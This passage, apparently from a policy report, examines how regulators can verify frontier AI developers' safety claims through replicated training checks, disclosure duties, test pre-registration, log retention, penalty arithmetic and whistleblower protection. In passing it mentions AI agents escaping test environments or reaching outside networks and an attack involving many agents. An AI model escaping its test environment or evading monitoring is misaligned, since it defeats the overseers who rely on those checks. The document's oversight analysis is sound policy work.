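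Officials could also check a training run by repeating small parts of it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the developer saves copies of the model as it trains. A checker picks some of the intervals between copies, repeats the training with the data the developer reports using, and sees whether the result matches the next copy. If a run cost $500 million, repeating 1 per cent of it would cost about $5 million. But the checker needs the parameters and the data, so both sides would have to trust the place where the check happens.

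Each of these methods proves only that a particular computation took place. A developer could run a test 17 times in a sealed processor and submit the signed statement from the one successful attempt. The test itself could also be poor. Officials could reduce selective reporting by combining the proofs with cloud records. If the proofs accounted for 60 per cent of the chip time that a developer had bought, officials could look for unreported runs in the other 40 per cent. This would work only if they knew about all the developer's chips, and no regulator yet operates such a system. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested in October that the country could use its experience in semiconductor design to develop this kind of technology.

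### The cost of letting outsiders in

Access to parameters carries the greatest security risk. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A version without safeguards would be especially useful to criminals. In May, when the Commission was discussing access to OpenAI's cyber model, journalists asked how it would keep the model safe. The Commission's spokesman promised only that it would take the necessary precautions.

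These risks are a reason to keep the model with the developer. Evaluators can query a version without safeguards on the developer's servers, as METR did, or work with the parameters through software that reports internal calculations but prevents copying. They can also work on company computers in the developer's offices. Each arrangement lets the developer record what the evaluators do, which helps detect theft but also shows the developer which tests they are running and what they suspect. An inspector looking for deliberate concealment would sometimes need a copy on machines the developer cannot monitor. S. 5061 would give the NSA a copy of every registered model. The agency has more experience of guarding secrets than most regulators, but its collection would be an extremely attractive target for thieves.

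Transcripts in logs can contain customers' personal information and details of unpatched security flaws, and employees may accidentally reveal trade secrets in interviews. Anthropic deals with this by excluding a few categories of information in advance. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo allows it to withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, which a company could apply to almost anything an assessor might want to see. Having an independent official read the withheld material and decide whether the reason is genuine would protect the secret without leaving the decision to the developer. OpenAI's announcement includes a process for resolving disputes, but an assessor that loses a dispute has no legal right to the material.

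Demands for access can also affect which countries get new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. She attributes this to regulatory friction and fears that inspection powers would make it worse. The British delays came before the clause was proposed, so its inspection powers cannot have caused them. But some developers might well stay away from a small market that demanded parameters or lengthy inspections on its own. Regulators could lower that risk by sharing one evaluation among several countries, as long as each could see the underlying results and ask for further tests.

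## Duties and penalties that make developers' statements more reliable

Regulators can make a developer's submission more reliable without sending anyone into the company. A law can require the developer to disclose unfavourable facts, have a named person certify that the file is complete, announce tests before running them, and keep its logs. It can also punish false or misleading statements. These rules are much cheaper than inspections, but they all depend on somebody finding out when a developer breaks them.

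### Turning an omission into a false statement

A duty to disclose adverse facts works like the duty of candour in courts that hear only one side. A developer that submits five clean test runs out of twenty and leaves out the alarming ones breaks the duty, even if every log it submits is genuine. The duty also covers facts that officials would not have thought to ask about. It cannot cover facts the developer doesn't know, and it relies on the developer to judge which facts count against it. FBI agents made that judgement badly in the Carter Page case.

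Current AI laws impose only parts of this duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same ban in almost the same words.

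A developer can break these laws by telling a half-truth. If it announced that its latest security test had found no escapes, but left out that ten earlier tests had found several, the announcement would probably be misleading. But a developer that never mentions its security tests has made no statement about them that could mislead. The EU's AI Act is stricter about replies to demands for records, because the Commission can also fine a developer for supplying "incomplete" information.

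A signed statement that a record is complete makes it easier to hold a developer responsible for omissions. The head of safety might sign a declaration that the attached list contains every cybersecurity test the company ran on a model between 1 March and 1 June, including tests that staff stopped early. If a test is missing, the declaration is false, and officials don't have to argue about whether the rest of the file was misleading. A promise to include "all relevant results" would be much weaker, because the signer would decide what was relevant. The FBI agents who signed Woods forms vouched only for the statements in an application, not that it was complete.

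American chief executives and finance chiefs have signed statements about their companies' accounts since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron. They certify that, to their knowledge, the accounts do not mislead readers by omitting a material fact. The first chief executive tried under this law was Richard Scrushy, whose hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

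The head of an AI company could say the same about a failed test, and it might be true. A company can reduce this problem by having each team's leader sign for that team's tests before an executive signs for all of them. Investigators would then know who should have reported a missing test. Signatures cannot reveal unrecorded tests or unnoticed faults.

### The nuclear rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has a short rule that covers both incomplete files and bad news that arrives later. The first paragraph of the rule, *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987, 10 CFR 50.9), requires information from an applicant or licence holder to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". This applies to what a company sends the NRC and to the records it has to keep. A company can break this requirement without meaning to mislead, for example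 through a careless omission.

The second paragraph requires companies to volunteer information with significant implications for public health and safety, or for national security, within two working days of identifying it. A company violates this paragraph only if it has identified the information as significant. This protects honest companies from being judged in hindsight, since almost any note in the archive can look important after an accident. But it also gives companies a reason not to assess a worrying observation. Under the same rule, an AI developer would not be in violation if its monitoring software flagged an agent that had reached an outside network and nobody read the alert.

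The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio showed what the rule can and can't do. In 2001 the NRC asked plant operators about cracks in the metal tubes that pass through a reactor's lid. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, described its past inspections and persuaded the agency to let the plant run until February 2002. The company did not make clear that boric acid deposits had kept inspectors from seeing the whole lid. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant.

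The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005 for violations that included giving it inaccurate and incomplete information, and the company agreed the next year to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The rule requiring accurate and complete information gave the agency clear grounds to punish a misleading account. But the omission was discovered during repair work, months after officials had relied on the company's account, even though NRC inspectors were stationed at the plant throughout.

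The NRC evidently still finds the wording useful, because its newer rules for licensing reactors include a similar section (eCFR, *Completeness and accuracy of information*). An AI law could copy the first paragraph almost word for word. It would need to add to the second a duty to assess certain kinds of alerts within a set number of days, so that ignoring them would also be a violation.

### Registering tests before running them

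Under advance registration, a developer would tell the regulator about a test before running it. The entry would name the model, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the date results were due. If no results arrived, officials would know they were missing, which they can't tell from a file of finished reports. Registering the scoring rule would also prevent a developer from choosing afterwards among results as different as METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

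Registering clinical trials can expose missing results without making anyone supply them. The 2007 US law on trial registration normally gives companies and universities a year after collecting a trial's main data to post the results, and the FDA can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) reported in *The Lancet* that, of 4,209 trials due to post results, only 41 per cent had done so on time and 64 per cent had done so at all. Companies obeyed the law more often than universities. The FDA had fined nobody, and it did not send its first formal notice of non-compliance until April 2021.

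The register made it possible for researchers to count the roughly 1,500 trials with no results, and to check whether published articles matched the registered plans. In 2019, Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found discrepancies in 58 that they thought needed a correction. They wrote to the journals about all 58, but the journals published only 23 of the letters.

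There is some evidence that registration changes results as well as exposing gaps. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large US government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 57 per cent reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. The 25 published later were all registered in advance, and only 8 per cent of them reported such a benefit. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, making the benefit of a new treatment harder to detect.

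An AI developer could secretly rehearse a test before registering it. If officials accepted only registered results, the dangerous model in the five-of-twenty example would still have only about a 17 per cent chance of producing five clean runs in a new series, however often the developer had rehearsed. But rehearsals would show the developer which tests its model passes reliably, and it could register only those. The authority would therefore have to choose some of the tests itself and count how many series the developer registered.

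Neither state law requires advance registration. New York could perhaps add it without a new law, because the office that administers RAISE can create further reporting requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley.

### Keeping the logs

An investigator can prove a completeness statement false only if the omitted records still exist. Under the narrow retention rule in both SB 53 and RAISE, a developer that redacts information from a document it must publish has to keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer that left a failed test out of the document entirely could delete the test's transcripts the following week without breaking this rule.

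Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation has been a separate crime since 2002, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Congress passed the law after Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded documents. But prosecutors have to prove intent, which is difficult if a company's ordinary policy is to delete all its logs after 30 days.

Storage costs are a poor reason to delete text. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face attack produced five million tokens, at about four bytes a token, their transcripts would total 24 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. Customers' privacy is a better reason to delete logs, and a law could allow for it by requiring developers to keep logs of internal tests longer than customers' conversations.

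Keeping records mainly helps when somebody already suspects a problem, because officials can then compare the developer's account with its records from the time. But a retention rule can't preserve events that the developer never logged. A useful rule would therefore specify what developers have to record, such as every test run and every attempt by an agent to leave its test environment, and how long they have to keep those records.

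### When concealment pays

The economist Gary Becker (1968) analysed lawbreaking as a choice between costs and benefits. Applied to a developer, his reasoning gives a simple condition. Let G be what the company gains by hiding something, p the probability that somebody detects it and F the penalty. Concealment pays when

G > p × F

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines under the AI Act at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €40 billion. The maximum fine is €1.2 billion, so if the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the expected penalty is at most €120 million. If hiding a bad test result lets the company release a model three months early and earn an extra €200 million, it profits from hiding the result. The chance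 of detection would have to reach about 17 per cent for the expected penalty to match that gain.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty under the AI Act (maximum €1.2 billion) | Expected penalty under SB 53 (maximum $1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €12 million | $10,000 |
| 10% | €120 million | $100,000 |
| 50% | €600 million | $500,000 |

These figures are based on the maximum fine, which officials might not impose. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel a fine.

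In theory, a government could make up for poor detection by raising the penalty. If the chance of detection were 1 per cent, the fine would have to be €20 billion, half of the company's annual turnover, to cancel out a gain of €200 million. A court would be unlikely to consider that proportionate. The company might not be able to pay, and the managers who hid the result could have left years earlier. If nobody can detect the omission, a fine of any size has an expected cost of zero.

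People also don't respond equally to the two parts of p × F. The criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013) reviewed research on deterrence and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. He was writing about ordinary crime, but Volkswagen's managers may have reasoned similarly. The emissions scandal eventually cost the company more than €30 billion, which would have deterred almost anyone who expected to be caught.

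Detection can also prevent harm. If officials discover a hidden test result in time, they can keep the model off the market, whereas a fine imposed three years later does not help the people the model has harmed.

The condition leaves out some deterrents to concealment, including lawsuits, lost customers and difficulty hiring people who care about safety. Many employees would also disclose a danger simply because they thought it right. The expected fine matters most when a company is under financial pressure and its managers have convinced themselves that the result was probably a mistake.

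A penalty would be easier to collect if developers paid the money in advance. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers joining a voluntary reporting scheme could make an upfront payment and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. An authority would still have to detect bad faith before it could keep the money.

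### Three laws compared

| | SB 53 | RAISE | AI Act, Article 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading conduct it covers | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework | The same | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
| Fault | None if the statement was in good faith and reasonable | The same | Intention or negligence |
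| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can face it | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | Any provider of a general-purpose model |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general, in court | The state attorney general, in court | The Commission, subject to review by the Court of Justice |

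For the developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the European maximum is more than a thousand times the Californian one. Even if detection were certain, a developer would pay at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. The attorney general might count several false statements as separate violations, but it would take hundreds of violations for the penalties to outweigh a gain of €200 million.

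Both state penalties used to be higher. Late amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the present amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its office will also be able to charge developers $1,000 a day for failing to file a registration statement or to correct false information in it.

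Both state laws ban every frontier developer from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalties apply only to large developers, those above a revenue threshold. A well-funded newcomer with a powerful model but too few customers to reach the threshold could therefore break the ban without facing a penalty under either provision.

In Europe, the maximum fine depends on whom the company misleads. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists a maximum of 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million for misleading national authorities or the bodies that certify AI systems. For a large company, the maximum fine for misleading the Commission about a general-purpose model can be three times as high.

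Federal penalties could be much heavier than the states'. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with penalties of up to $1 million a day. At that rate, a violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million. A daily penalty is useful because a company saves money by admitting a violation early. Saxena reports that the draft's authors later split it into 11 bills and introduced the safety rules separately as the FRONTIER Act.

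### The fear of finding out

A heavy penalty for hiding known dangers can discourage a company from looking for them. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal obligation to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Suppose a test has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a serious fault, and disclosing the fault would delay a release at a cost of €300 million. Running the test then has an expected cost of €60 million, plus the cost of the test itself. If the law punishes only the concealment of known results, the company can avoid both these costs and the fine by not testing. Raising the fine gives a company more reason to disclose a fault it has found, without encouraging it to test.

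The good-faith exceptions in the state laws only partly allow for this. A developer has to show that its statement was reasonable as well as sincere, and a court might find it unreasonable to call a model safe without having tested it. But the developer could avoid the question by making a more modest statement. Requiring certain tests is more effective, because a developer then can't avoid its duty to disclose the results by not running the tests.

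Companies can also stop writing problems down plainly. In a 2008 presentation, General Motors advised employees to avoid 69 words and phrases in their reports, and to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". US regulators published the presentation in 2014, when they fined the company $35 million for reporting a faulty ignition switch too late. Companies have sensible reasons to discourage engineers from exaggerating, but euphemisms make it harder for a colleague, let alone a regulator, to notice that something is dangerous. An AI company could similarly train its staff to call a model's escape from a test environment an "unexpected network event".

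Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, which protect companies from some of the legal liability that reporting might bring, together with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A limited amnesty drew out many overdue reports from the US chemical industry, where companies must tell the EPA about evidence that a chemical presents a substantial risk. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap penalties at $1 million for each company that searched its files and handed over reports it should already have submitted. Companies produced more than 10,000 studies and reports.

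A safe harbour can be too generous. A developer that expects another amnesty has less reason to report on time, and people harmed by a model might lose the chance to sue. Protecting only prompt reports, and waiving only the penalties for lateness, not those for the harm itself, would reduce both problems.

### Employees who speak up

Employees often know what a submission leaves out, so they can make detection more likely at very little cost to the regulator. Suppose 20 people know about a hidden test result, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. For the developer with a maximum fine of €1.2 billion, this raises the expected penalty to about €400 million, which is more than the €200 million gained by concealment. If only three people know, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, so a company with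 something to hide has a reason to tell as few people as possible. In practice, employees' decisions are not fully independent, because colleagues influence one another and may all keep quiet for the same reason.

In at least one case, an insider corrected an AI company's public account. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft's spokesman denied this, saying the tests had not used any OpenAI model. Later that month, the spokesman confirmed that the tests had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. The tests had begun in 2022, and until Kokotajlo spoke, the public had no way of knowing that the companies had bypassed their own procedure.

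In its exit papers, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose about $1.7 million, but OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists exposed it.

SB 53 bans contracts that stop certain employees from reporting dangers, and forbids developers to retaliate against those who report. To be protected, a report must concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

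This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Because the definition mentions only employees, it probably leaves out contractors. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation, but an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no law may have little protection. SB 53 also protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues, not those made to newspapers or outside evaluators. The law therefore probably would not have covered Kokotajlo's disclosure, or the conversations with evaluators that two researchers believe led OpenAI to dismiss them in October.

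RAISE has no whistleblower section, but New York's general employment law provides much of the missing protection. It covers current and former employees, and some contractors, who report violations or substantial dangers to public health or safety.

European law protects more people, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches. It also protects people who go public, including through the press, if officials fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. But the Directive's protection applies only to suspected breaches of EU law, and many frontier researchers work in California, where a European rule against dismissal may not help them.

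The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act would create federal protection in the United States for current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The last category matters because a developer can mishandle a danger without breaking any existing rule. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it is still pending, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press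 for laws on frontier model safety, but considers the laws' scope and timing uncertain under a divided government.

Protection from dismissal doesn't compensate an employee for a damaged career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to large penalties. SB 53 offers no reward, and 30 per cent of its maximum penalty would be $300,000, much less than the shares Kokotajlo expected to lose. Rewards might also attract weak or malicious complaints, which a small office would have to investigate. Employees can report only what somebody in the company has noticed, so whistleblowers can't help with an agent whose behaviour nobody has examined.
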